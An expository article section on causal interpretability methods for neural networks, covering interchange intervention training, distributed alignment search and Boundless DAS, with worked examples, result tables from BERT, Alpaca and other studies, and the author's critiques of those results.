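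### Distilling a language model

In the character study, a program or an existing example supplied the label, but another network can also supply it. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, usually by matching its outputs and hidden states. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) adds a loss term that trains the student to match the teacher's output after a swap.

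For example, the two inputs are "I ate some ___" and "The water ___ solid". In both the teacher and the aligned layer of the student, the researchers copy the hidden state above one token from the second run into the first. The teacher might now fill the blank with "pizza" and the student with "salad", and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This reverses the usual direction of IIT, because the student is the high-level model and the simpler model is trained to match the more complex one.

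Wu and colleagues used the 12-layer BERT as the teacher and trained students with 6 or 3 layers on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They averaged the results over 15 runs. The table shows results for the 6-layer student. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts hidden words, so lower is better. GLUE is a set of language understanding tests, CoNLL-2003 tests finding names in text, and SQuAD tests answering questions about a passage.

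| Training | Perplexity | GLUE | CoNLL-2003 (F1) | SQuAD (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 15.69 | 75.80 | 92.12 | 70.23 |
| With swaps, all layers aligned | 13.59 | 76.67 | 92.35 | 71.96 |
| With swaps, hidden states also matched after the swap | 13.45 | 77.14 | 92.35 | 71.94 |

The gains are consistent but small. Wu and colleagues report a relative improvement of 1.77% on GLUE, or 1.34 points. They also stress that their student keeps 97% of the GLUE score of a published student trained on over 30 times as much text, but standard distillation on the same small dataset already keeps 95%.

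For the 3-layer student, the paper's table shows SQuAD exact match rising from 26.04 to almost 59. The 26.04 is probably a copying error, since the row below lists the same number and standard deviation as a perplexity.

It is also unclear how much of the gains come from causal structure. Aligning only the middle layer, or only late layers of the teacher, improved GLUE scores by about as much as aligning everything. If the student were learning the teacher's computation step by step, the choice of alignment should matter more. The extra training signal may explain much of the result.

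### Explaining a black-box classifier

A user of a classifier may want to know how its output on a restaurant review would change if the food had been bad. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) answers such questions with a second network, the proxy, which starts as a copy of the classifier. The proxy is trained mainly to match the classifier's output on ordinary reviews and, after an interchange intervention, to match the classifier's output on a review rewritten to reflect the change.

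CEBaB, the dataset for these experiments, starts from 2,299 reviews, which people edited to change one of four concepts (food, service, noise or ambiance), for a total of 15,089 texts. In BERT, each concept has a block of 192 numbers in one hidden state at layer 10. To simulate bad food, the proxy runs on the original review with its food block replaced by the one from any review that complains about the food. The label is the classifier's output on the human-edited version. If no edited version exists, a different review with the right combination of concepts can be used instead.

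Once trained, the proxy no longer needs edited reviews. Wu and colleagues measured its error as the distance between the predicted and true changes in the classifier's scores. The error for BERT was 0.45 when training used human edits, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method on this dataset. Errors were clearly higher when training used the stand-in reviews.

A simpler proxy, trained without swaps, reads an extra token that describes the change. Its error for BERT was 0.45, the same as that of the proxy trained with swaps. Asking GPT-3 to rewrite the review and running the classifier on the result was also competitive. For an older recurrent network, this GPT-3 method had an error of 0.49, lower than the 0.54 of the proxy trained with swaps.

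The argument for swaps therefore depends on their effect inside the network. When the proxy replaces the classifier and is used to explain its own predictions, the version with swaps has the lower error (0.38 against 0.42 for BERT). Researchers can also use it to trace which words act through which concept, though the evidence for this is a single worked example. In that review, the noise block responded mainly to "loud", but the service block wrongly responded to "delicious".

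Two later works also use IIT on models that handle more than text. CAuSE has a similar aim to the proxies. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) concerns CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image, and describes IIT together with the rotated swaps of DAS.

### Predicting blood glucose

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* uses the physiological simulator simglucose as its high-level model. The US Food and Drug Administration has accepted simglucose for testing insulin treatments. It tracks 13 quantities in a patient with type 1 diabetes, such as glucose in the stomach and insulin in the liver. The network has 13 small modules, connected in the same pattern as these quantities. A swap replaces one module's output with its value for another patient, and the simulator computes the blood glucose level that should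 result.

The researchers collapsed the simulator's time steps and deleted terms that formed feedback loops so that it would fit a network that predicts in a single step. The network predicted glucose 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. With the amended simulator, IIT gave lower average errors than standard training at all four times. Its squared error was lower by 96 (mg/dL)² at 60 minutes and by 128 at 120 minutes. The two methods' spreads of results overlapped, and the sample was too small for a significance test.

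With the feedback terms restored, none of the four network designs improved on every measure at every time point. The best had a squared error of 1,340 at 60 minutes, compared with about 500 for two earlier models, which were tested on fewer patients. All the patients were simulated, and the same simulator produced both the data and the labels for the swaps, so the results don't show that IIT would help with real patients.

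When split by module, the loss was slightly higher for glucose in the plasma, in the tissues and under the skin, so the network reproduced those mechanisms less well. A doctor or engineer could use this breakdown to see which part of a model to distrust.

If the simulator is wrong, IIT trains the network to reproduce its errors. Tomaszewski's self-interventional method avoids this risk by learning from the measured effects of the network's own interventions. When he shuffled which effect belonged to which intervention, prediction error rose from 0.0138 to 0.0740, so the method learns something specific about the network. Its practical value is less certain. Using the learned predictions to choose changes to the network worked better than choosing at random, but not significantly better than using a simple record of effects already measured. On CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, the method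 was no better than searching directly for repairs with the same budget.

### Accuracy, training time and scale

These studies report little loss of accuracy on the trained task. T5-small and the distilled students improved in every comparison. On human-edited reviews, the proxy trained with swaps scored 0.69 for BERT, against 0.70 for the original classifier, on a scale from 0 to 1. The corresponding scores were 0.71 against 0.70 for RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), 0.68 against 0.65 for GPT-2, and 0.59 against 0.60 for the recurrent network. An unsuitable alignment can still lower accuracy, as alignment with BERT's early layers did on MQNLI. The proxy and T5 experiments fine-tuned networks for particular tasks and scored them on those tasks, so they don't show whether a general-purpose model would keep its other abilities.

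In a sweep over four tasks, strict IIT gave the best results when the strictness loss had half the weight of the other two losses. Lower weights reduced test scores by up to 20%, and higher weights by up to 10%.

Swaps also slow training, since each one needs a run on the source as well as the base. Huang and colleagues report that T5-small took 2.5 times as long to train with IIT. Running the finished model needs no extra computation, because the swaps happen only during training.

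The networks in these studies are small. T5-small has 60 million parameters, about one three-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and the largest language models trained with swaps have 12 layers. Each InterpBench network performs only one task, and most took one to eight hours to train on a single graphics processor. Gupta and colleagues warn that results on the InterpBench networks may not carry over to larger models.

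## Distributed alignment search: fitting a rotation to a frozen network

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the IIT loss but freezes the network's weights, so gradient descent adjusts only the alignment. Since the network doesn't change, a high IIA after DAS is evidence about the original network.

### Rotating a hidden state before the swap

The small network for "p and q" from the first section computes H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, and its output is H1 + H2 − 1.8. The network wrongly output F when the value of H1 from the run on (1, 1) replaced H1 in the run on (0, 1).

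Each hidden state of this network is a point on a plane, with H1 on the horizontal axis and H2 on the vertical axis. The input weights take the point (p, q) and turn it by 20 degrees around the origin. Turning it back gives two new coordinates:

Y1 = 0.94 × H1 + 0.34 × H2

Y2 = −0.34 × H1 + 0.94 × H2

Substituting the formulas for H1 and H2 gives Y1 = p and Y2 = q. A turn of this kind is a rotation. It keeps all distances and angles, and the opposite turn undoes it exactly. The direction (0.94, 0.34), which draws on both neurons, holds p, though no single neuron does.

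The rotated swap for the same base and source goes as follows.

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the hidden states, (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source.
2. Rotate both states by −20 degrees, which gives (0, 1) and (1, 1).
3. Copy the first coordinate of the source into the base, which gives (1, 1).
4. Rotate the result by +20 degrees, which gives (0.60, 1.28).
5. Run the rest of the network. The output is 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, so the network answers T, as the algorithm does.

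| Hidden state | H1 | H2 | Y1 | Y2 | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 | −1.20 | F |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | T |
| Base with H1 from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 | −0.26 | F |
| Base with Y1 from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | T |

The third row shows why the neuron swap fails. The swap raises p only to 0.88 and lowers q to 0.68, although the algorithm leaves q unchanged.

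Even so, the neuron swap gives the counterfactual label in 30 of the 32 possible swaps on this network, an IIA of 93.75%. Any rotation between about 14 and 23 degrees, not just 20, gets all 32 swaps right, because IIA depends only on which side of zero the output falls. A perfect IIA therefore determines a variable's direction only to within some margin.

### The swap as a formula

DAS rotates a hidden state h of n numbers with an n-by-n matrix R, whose rows are n directions of length 1, all perpendicular to each other. Such a matrix is orthogonal, and its inverse is its transpose. (An orthogonal matrix can also mirror the space, but this doesn't affect a swap.) Multiplying h by R gives its coordinates along the n directions. DAS assigns each high-level variable a block of these coordinates, and the corresponding directions span the variable's subspace.

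Geiger and colleagues call the swap a distributed interchange intervention. For a base state h_b and a source state h_s, the new state is

h_new = R⁻¹( Proj₀(R h_b) + Proj₁(R h_s) )

Proj₁ keeps the variable's coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and Proj₀ does the opposite. With several variables, each adds a term with its own block of coordinates and its own source, and Proj₀ keeps the coordinates not assigned to any variable. The definition allows R to be any invertible function, but Geiger and colleagues use rotations in all their experiments.

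For a single variable with k coordinates, the formula simplifies. Let P be the n-by-k matrix whose columns are the variable's k directions. Keeping only those coordinates of a state h and rotating back gives PPᵀh, so the part of the base that the swap preserves is h_b − PPᵀh_b. Adding the source's part gives

h_new = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The intervention subtracts the base state from the source state, keeps the part of the difference that lies in the subspace, and adds that part to the base state.

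For the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0), the source's hidden state minus the base's is (1.28, −0.60). P is the single direction (0.94, 0.34), and the difference along it is 0.94 × 1.28 − 0.34 × 0.60 ≈ 1. Adding 1 × (0.94, 0.34) to the base's hidden state gives (0.60, 1.28), which is the network's hidden state on the input (1, 1). Neither run produced this state, which combines p from the source with q from the base, as the algorithm does when we swap V1.

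The short formula also shows that R affects a swap only through PPᵀ. Rotating the k directions within their subspace leaves PPᵀ, and therefore every swap, unchanged. DAS can therefore find a variable's subspace, but the individual directions it returns within that subspace are arbitrary.

A second benefit is a smaller matrix. The full matrix for a state of 512 numbers has 262,144 entries, while a two-dimensional subspace needs only 512 × 2 = 1,024. The full matrix for rotating the states above all of BERT's tokens together would be far too large to use. Geiger and colleagues put its size at 15.4 billion entries, though 512 tokens (BERT's maximum) of 768 numbers each would come to about 155 billion. The low-rank version in the pyvene library stores only the directions in the subspace.

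Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced representation fine-tuning in 2024. Its low-rank edit uses the same formula but replaces the source's coordinates with ones that a small trained function computes from the base state, so it needs no source run. The method trains the edit to improve a language model's performance on a task.

DAS also assumes that different variables occupy perpendicular subspaces. Laird's explainer *Distributed Alignment Search* (2024) derives this from the variables' independence, but independent variables can lie along directions that are not perpendicular. If a network stored p along (1, 0) and q along (0.6, 0.8), no rotation could swap p exactly without also swapping part of q. Separating the two would require a more flexible alignment map.

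### Learning the rotation

In the small network we could work out the angle from the weights. In a larger network, DAS finds the rotation by minimising

L(θ) = Σ over all pairs (b, s) of Loss( H[V ← V(s)](b), N[h ← h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)](b) )

This is the IIT loss, except that the swap acts on a subspace instead of a group of neurons, and θ stands for the rotation's parameters instead of the network's weights. Geiger and colleagues use cross-entropy for Loss.

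When the algorithm has two variables, they randomly choose for each training example whether to swap one variable using one source or both variables using two sources. The loss therefore covers joint swaps, unlike the guarantee for IIT with a separate loss for each variable.

Wu and colleagues give an example of one training step on GPT-2. The base is "The capital of Spain is" and the source is "The capital of Italy is". The site is the output of layer 8 above the country's name, and the subspace is one-dimensional. The swap should make GPT-2 complete the base with "Rome", so the loss is the cross-entropy between GPT-2's prediction and that word.

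Backpropagation carries the error down through the layers above the site to the edited state and then into P, where it can stop. The layers below the site, which IIT would train, are frozen, so training does not change h_b or h_s, only the choice of directions.

Ordinary gradient steps adjust each entry of R separately, so its rows would soon no longer be perpendicular or of length 1, and R would no longer be a rotation. DAS instead trains a different set of numbers, which a formula turns into an orthogonal matrix. Geiger and colleagues use a PyTorch function for this.

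One formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix is the matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ..., where every entry of A is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. In two dimensions, A has one free number, a, and the exponential is the rotation by the angle a, so gradient descent can change a by any amount and the result is still a rotation. Geiger and colleagues consider orthogonality crucial because it makes the search rotate the state without rescaling it.

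Gradient descent can't optimise IIA directly. As the angle changes, IIA stays constant until the predicted label for some swap flips, and then it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Cross-entropy changes smoothly, but the rotation with the lowest cross-entropy isn't always the one with the highest IIA.

The conjunction network is an example. If we convert its output to a probability in the usual way, the average cross-entropy over the 32 swaps is lowest at about 10 degrees, where two swaps still fail. At that angle, the probability of the correct output is slightly lower on those two swaps but rises by more on others. This is an extreme case because the network's outputs for T are barely above zero, but it illustrates how training can finish with an IIA slightly below the best possible.

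### What remains to be chosen by hand

DAS removes the need to search over groups of neurons, but the researcher still chooses the algorithm, the site and the number of dimensions for each variable. The researcher also needs a way to generate pairs of inputs that differ in the algorithm's variables.

Each choice of site and size needs its own training run. Laird describes the search for the right size as exhaustive and notes that it must be repeated for every variable. Boundless DAS, a later version, learns the size during training.

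The result also depends on the starting rotation, because gradient descent can settle on a local optimum. Geiger and colleagues therefore trained each rotation from three random starts and kept the best result.

A single run still takes far less time than the search it replaces. On the equality task described below, trying 32 groups of neurons took 31 seconds and DAS took 502. Trying every way of choosing 16 neurons out of 32 would have taken about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or 19 years. For one hidden state of BERT, DAS took 1,105 seconds, while a full search would take an estimated 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds.

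### Comparing two pairs of objects

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on hierarchical equality, a task psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The hand-written network in the first section performs the same task, but these networks learned it from data. The input is two pairs of objects, (w, x) and (y, z), where each object is a list of random numbers. The networks had three layers of 16 or 32 neurons and were trained on 1.92 million examples. They answered every test example correctly, including ones with new objects.

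The high-level models were three algorithms that all solve the task. The first computes both relations, w = x and y = z, and then compares them. The second has the left relation, w = x, as its only intermediate variable. The third has only the identity of the first object, w, as an intermediate variable and computes everything else in the final step.

The table gives the IIA in layer 1. The training data had equal numbers of each label, so an IIA of about 0.50 means the alignment is useless.

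| Neurons in layer | Dimensions per variable | Both relations | Left relation | First object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Brute-force search | | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Closest localist alignment | | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

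DAS finds the two relations almost perfectly in layer 1 and never finds the first object. A single layer can represent equality with just two neurons when each object is one number. One neuron can compute max(0, w − x) and the other max(0, x − w), so that their sum is zero only when w = x. Each neuron alone is also zero for half of the unequal pairs, so neither is enough by itself. The relation lies along the direction that adds the two neurons, which is the kind of variable that DAS looks for and a localist alignment misses.

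The IIA for both relations falls to at most 0.67 in layer 2 and 0.53 in layer 3. This is probably because the network has by then begun to merge the two relations into its answer, so a swap can no longer change one without the other.

Each figure is the best IIA from three runs, measured on the data that trained the rotation. Reusing the training data is harmless for these networks because the researchers fitted only a few free parameters to 640,000 swaps. Specifying a k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional state takes k(n − k) parameters, which is 64 for 8 dimensions out of 16. Taking the best of three runs favours DAS slightly.

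The results of the two baselines need more cautious interpretation. The brute-force search tested only blocks of adjacent neurons, even though the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. The other baseline, the closest localist alignment, is derived from the learned rotation matrix without further training. It repeatedly finds the largest entry in the matrix, matches the corresponding direction and neuron, and removes both.

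Neither method finds the best possible group of neurons. For the 16-neuron network, the researchers could have found it by testing all 12,870 ways to split the neurons evenly between the two relations, which would take about three and a half hours at the speed of their search. Without that test, the gap between 1.00 and 0.73 shows that rounding the learned directions to single neurons breaks the alignment, but not that every localist alignment fails.

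A low IIA after DAS can mean that the variable is absent or that the search failed. With 16 neurons and 8 dimensions per variable, the algorithm with both relations reaches an IIA of 1.00, so the 8 dimensions it assigns to the left relation should also work almost perfectly on their own. But in the left relation column, the run that searched for that relation alone reached only 0.90. If both runs used the same network, as the description of the experiment implies, gradient descent missed a better alignment.

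Geiger and colleagues propose that researchers use IIA to rank competing algorithms for the same network. By this evidence, a gap of ten points may be too small to rely on, but the gap between 1.00 and 0.52 is large enough. They also tested DAS on untrained networks to find out how far the search alone can raise IIA. The score rose only when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

### Word relations in BERT

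The second test used MoNLI, the one-word entailment examples on which Geiger and colleagues had searched BERT by hand in 2020. In MoNLI, "not" reverses the relation between the two words that differ. The new study trained BERT until it answered every training and held-out test example correctly, then ran DAS at layers 7, 9 and 11. It again used three high-level models. The first had variables for negation and the word relation, the second had a variable for the word relation alone, and the third had a variable for the identity of one of the two words.

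| Variables | Dimensions per variable | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and word relation | 64 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Negation and word relation | 256 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Word relation | 64 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Word relation | 256 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity of one word | 64 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Identity of one word | 256 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

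At layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, every swap of negation or the word relation gave the counterfactual label. In the 2020 study, the largest group of examples on which all swaps gave the counterfactual label was under 4% of the dataset. The difference can't all be attributed to DAS, because the two studies trained BERT differently, and the 2020 version still made mistakes on word pairs that had not appeared under negation in its training data.

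Enlarging the subspaces can lower IIA. At layer 11, the IIA for negation and the word relation together falls from 0.91 to 0.86 when each variable gets 256 dimensions instead of 64. The two variables then take up 512 of the 768 dimensions, so swapping both overwrites most of the base input's representation.

Reusing the training data does matter here. A 256-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional state has 131,072 free parameters, and the researchers fitted the rotation for the word relation to 10,000 swaps, so part of the training score can come from fitting those particular swaps. The 64-dimensional subspace also scores 1.00 with about a third as many free parameters, 45,056, but that is still several per swap. Accuracy on new swaps would be better evidence, and Geiger and colleagues do plot accuracy on unseen examples during training.

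The comparison with brute-force search is unusable for MoNLI because all nine of the preprint's brute-force figures are identical, to the second decimal, to those for hierarchical equality, although the networks and tasks are different. One row is almost certainly a copy of the other. Anyone citing a MoNLI baseline should check Geiger and colleagues' 2024 conference version. The closest localist alignment has its own figures for MoNLI, and it scored 0.51 for negation and the word relation at every layer.

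### Splitting a relation into its parts

A perfect IIA for a relation doesn't show what the subspace contains. Suppose BERT's layer 9 stores the words "sitars" and "instruments" but not the relation between them, and later layers compare the words. Swapping the whole subspace then copies both words from the source. The later layers compare the source's words instead of the base's and give the same answer as if the swap had replaced a stored relation, so the network passes the test in both cases.

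Geiger and colleagues therefore kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one on only the coordinates of the relation's subspace. They trained it so that half of the new coordinates would represent one object or word. If swapping that half changes just one of the two items, the subspace contains the items themselves.

On the equality task, the search failed to find the first object within the left relation's subspace, with an IIA between 0.50 and 0.51 for every network and size. On MoNLI the search succeeded, with an IIA of 0.97 when the relation's subspace had 64 or 128 dimensions and 0.98 when it had 256. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the equality networks encode an abstract relation, whereas BERT's apparent representation of entailment is a "data structure" that holds the identities of two words.

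The equality half of this conclusion holds up, but the second rotation adds little support for it. Any subspace of the relation's subspace is also a subspace of layer 1, and the earlier search for the first object through all of layer 1 had scored about 0.50. A search through part of the layer was therefore unlikely to find the first object.

In BERT, with 128 dimensions for the word's identity, a search through the whole state at layer 9 reached 0.93, while a search restricted to part of that state reached 0.98. The wider search should do at least as well, so this is another case in which gradient descent missed a better alignment. It suggests that starting from a good subspace makes the search easier.

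Replacing one word in a pair to make a source for the MoNLI test can produce a pair with no clear relation, such as "car" and "tree". To avoid this, Geiger and colleagues chose a new word that was more general or more specific than the base's premise word, formed a new word pair, and put the pair into another sentence from the dataset.

The new pair seems to consist of the base's own premise word and the new word. If so, the source always has the same relation that the swap should produce in the base. A subspace that held only the relation would then give the right answer every time, so the scores of 0.97 and 0.98 would not show that BERT stores the words separately.

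Sources with a different premise word would show whether the intervention copies the relation or the hypothesis word. For example, the base could have "dog" in the premise and "poodle" in the hypothesis, and the source could have "animal" and "mammal". Neither premise word entails its hypothesis word, so copying the relation from the source would leave the base's answer unchanged, but copying the word "mammal" would change it, because a dog is a mammal.

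## Boundless DAS: learning how large the subspace is

DAS needs a separate training run for each candidate subspace size. This was workable for layers of 16 or 32 neurons, but a hidden state in a language model with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 dimensions. One run at one site takes about an hour and a half on an A100 GPU, so trying every size there would take about 256 days. In practice, researchers try a few sizes and may miss a variable that fits none of them.

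In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size in the same run as the rotation.

### A boundary that gradient descent can move

A rotation can put any direction in any position, so a variable's subspace can always occupy a block of neighbouring coordinates. Once the block's position is free, all that remains to learn is where it ends. Gradient descent can't adjust a whole number of coordinates, because the swap stays the same until the number jumps from, say, 3 to 4. Boundless DAS instead uses a boundary that can take any value, and a mask that gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. For a variable whose block runs from boundary b₁ to boundary b₂, the weight of coordinate k is

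M_k = sigmoid((k − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − k)/β)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when x is 0. The first factor is close to 1 for coordinates well above the lower boundary, and the second is close to 1 for coordinates well below the upper boundary. The temperature β sets how gradual the edges are.

Suppose the boundaries are 0 and 3. At β = 1, coordinate 2 has weight sigmoid(2) × sigmoid(1) = 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.64, and coordinate 4, which lies outside the block, still has weight sigmoid(4) × sigmoid(−1) = 0.98 × 0.27 = 0.26. At β = 0.1, each sigmoid's argument is multiplied by ten, so the two weights become almost exactly 1 and 0.

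| Coordinate | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Coordinate 3 is exactly on the boundary, so its weight stays at about 0.5 however low the temperature gets. But a learned boundary is rarely a whole number. If it were 3.5, coordinate 3 would get a weight of 0.99 at β = 0.1.

The swap then mixes the two runs in proportion to the mask. With ∘ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, the edited state is

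h_new = R⁻¹( (1 − M) ∘ R h_b + M ∘ R h_s )

If coordinate 4 is 2 in the rotated base state and 10 in the rotated source state, it becomes 0.74 × 2 + 0.26 × 10 = 4.1 in the edited state at β = 1, and 2 at β = 0.1. With several variables, each has its own mask.

The loss is the DAS objective with this weighted swap instead of the ordinary one. Moving the boundary from 3 to 3.1 slightly raises the source's share of coordinate 4, and the loss changes smoothly. Gradient descent can therefore widen the block when swapping in more of the source helps the network give the counterfactual label, and narrow it when swapping in less would help.

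Wu and colleagues lowered β from 50 to 0.1 during training. At β = 50, the weights at an edge fall from 0.9 to 0.1 over about 220 coordinates, which means many coordinates influence where the boundary goes. By the end of training, the same fall takes less than half a coordinate, and the boundary hardly moves.

A partly mixed coordinate has no counterpart in the high-level model, where a variable takes either its base value or its source value. For evaluation, Boundless DAS therefore rounds every weight to 0 or 1, and the reported IIA comes from the resulting ordinary DAS swap.

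### What sets the width

The published loss contains no term that favours a small subspace. The tutorial code, *Boundless DAS* (Wu, 2023), which reproduces one of the study's results, adds the boundary itself to the loss, so a wider block lowers the loss only if its extra coordinates improve the fit enough to offset the penalty. Learning the width adds very little computation, since the code trains 16,777,218 numbers, only two more than the rotation matrix has entries.

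When a swap doesn't help, the boundary can shrink to zero, leaving no subspace. Wu and colleagues sampled 100 of their runs and separated out those in which this happened. In the rest, each variable's subspace shrank to 5–10% of the state while IIA held steady.

Between 5% and 10% of 4,096 dimensions is about 205 to 410. The variables were mostly true-or-false values, for which one direction would be enough in principle. The learned width is a size that works, but not necessarily the smallest that would. It may also depend on the weight of the penalty and the length of training. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) penalised the boundary with a weight of 0.05, allowed at most 128 dimensions, and looked for the subspace that distinguishes inputs from a low and a high frequency band. Boundless DAS reached an IIA of 1.0 with about 29 of 512 dimensions (5.7%) in Pythia-70m and about 12 of 2,048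 (0.6%) in the larger Pythia-1.4b. The settings, variable and networks all differ from the 2023 study's, so the comparison shows only that 5–10% is not a general rule.

### Price tags and four candidate algorithms

Wu and colleagues tried Boundless DAS on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that another Stanford group had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Finding a suitable task was hard, because it had to require an intermediate step and the model had to be good at it. The researchers tested several open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics, logic, question answering and code, and in most cases the models did badly.

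The task is a price-tagging game. Each prompt gives Alpaca a price bracket, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and then an amount, such as 3.50 dollars. Alpaca should answer yes if the amount lies inside the bracket and no if it doesn't. The three numbers vary from prompt to prompt between 0.00 and 9.99. The upper bound is always 2.50 to 7.50 above the lower one, because Alpaca made errors on narrower and wider brackets. Within these limits, it answered 85% of prompts correctly.

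Four algorithms solve the task perfectly, each with different intermediate variables:

- Left boundary: one variable records whether the amount is above the lower bound. The final step also checks the upper bound.
- Left and right boundary: two variables record the two checks, and the answer is yes if both are true.
- Mid-point distance: the variable is the middle of the bracket, for example 6.00 for a bracket from 3.50 to 8.50. The answer is yes if the amount lies within half the bracket's length, here 2.50, of the middle.
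- Bracket identity: the variable is the pair of bounds, and the final step compares the amount with both.

In one training pair that tests the first algorithm, the base has the bracket 2.50–7.50 and the amount 1.50, and the source has the bracket 3.50–8.50 and the amount 9.50. The correct answer to both is no. But the source's amount is above its lower bound, so copying the result of that check into the base makes the base pass too. The base's amount is also below 7.50, so the counterfactual label is yes, whereas copying the source's answer would give no.

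Boundless DAS still handles one site at a time, so the researchers had to choose which sites to test. They used layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 of Alpaca's 32, and every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt, plus the token before that digit as a control. Each experiment used 20,000 training pairs and three random starts, of which they kept the one with the best IIA. When the algorithm had two variables, both got subspaces of the same size. The experiments took about two weeks in total on 16 A100s.

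| Algorithm | Highest IIA at any site | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

These scores come from 1,000 held-out examples, unlike those in the first DAS study. Taking the best of many sites and three starts inflates all four slightly, but on a test of that size, random variation in an accuracy near 0.9 is only about one point, much less than the gap between the first two algorithms and the last two.

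The four-point gap between the left-boundary and both-boundaries algorithms doesn't favour the simpler one, because the two are compatible. If Alpaca computes both checks, it also computes the left one, and the left-boundary algorithm includes the other check in its final step. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower score for both boundaries to the greater difficulty of aligning two variables at once.

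### Where the checks appear

For the two boundary algorithms, only a few sites have high scores. The checks are already present at layer 10 above token 75 of the 82-token prompt, one or two tokens after the amount. IIA there is 0.83 for both boundaries, compared with 0.53 for a random rotation. Scores drop at tokens 76 to 79 and rise again at the end of the prompt in later layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca works out the checks near token 75 and later copies them to the final token, where it produces its answer. The two weaker algorithms score above the baseline nearly everywhere.

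We would also see high scores at two places if Alpaca computed the checks twice, so the map alone doesn't establish copying. In the informal notebook *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms*, Wu, Du and Pimentel (2023) tested which of the two places matters. At layer 15, they swapped the learned subspaces at tokens 75 and 80 at the same time, using a different source for each. When the two sources disagreed about the lower bound, Alpaca's answer tended to follow token 75. They say the finding needs more tests.

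The earlier token's value can't always override the later one's. In Wu's tutorial, a swap at token 80 alone reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.96, although token 75 still held the base input's value.

The notebook also gives reason to question the baseline. Under the scheme it prints for drawing pairs in one test, a network that ignored every swap and answered every base input correctly would match 65% of the counterfactual labels. In another test, a subspace learned for token 78 but applied at token 75 scored 0.64. If the main study drew its pairs in a similar way, the left-boundary result is about 25 points above a swap that does nothing, not 40. The notebook's check on the bracket-identity algorithm can't be used to answer this question, because the code trains a subspace at token 81 and tests it at token 75.

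### Do the subspaces carry over?

A rotation of a 4,096-dimensional state has over 8 million free parameters, and 20,000 training pairs are too few to determine them all. The learned subspace might therefore work only on prompts similar to its training prompts. Wu and colleagues tested this by keeping the learned alignment fixed and changing the prompts.

| Test | Task accuracy | Highest IIA | Correlation with main results |
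|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed bracket (training) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| New bracket | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Answers "True" and "False" | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Only inputs Alpaca gets right | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Only inputs Alpaca gets wrong | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The last column compares the pattern of scores across layers and tokens with the pattern in the original experiment. The two bracket rows cover the left boundary, and the other rows cover both boundaries.

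For the new bracket, the researchers trained the alignment on prompts that all used the same bracket, 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, and tested it on prompts that used 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. If the subspace had represented "more than 5.49" instead of "more than the lower bound", it should have failed on the second set, but IIA didn't drop. Both brackets were 3.00 dollars wide, so the test doesn't show whether a change of width would matter.

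In the next test, each prompt began with one of 20 irrelevant sentences written by GPT-4, such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams." These sentences also shifted the position of every later token. The highest IIA fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

Changing the answer words to "True" and "False" had the same small effect on the highest score, but it reduced IIA at the last token in the top layers. The hidden state there probably encodes the word Alpaca is about to produce, so a subspace fitted to "Yes" and "No" doesn't transfer to the new words. Excluding the last token's top three layers raises the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92.

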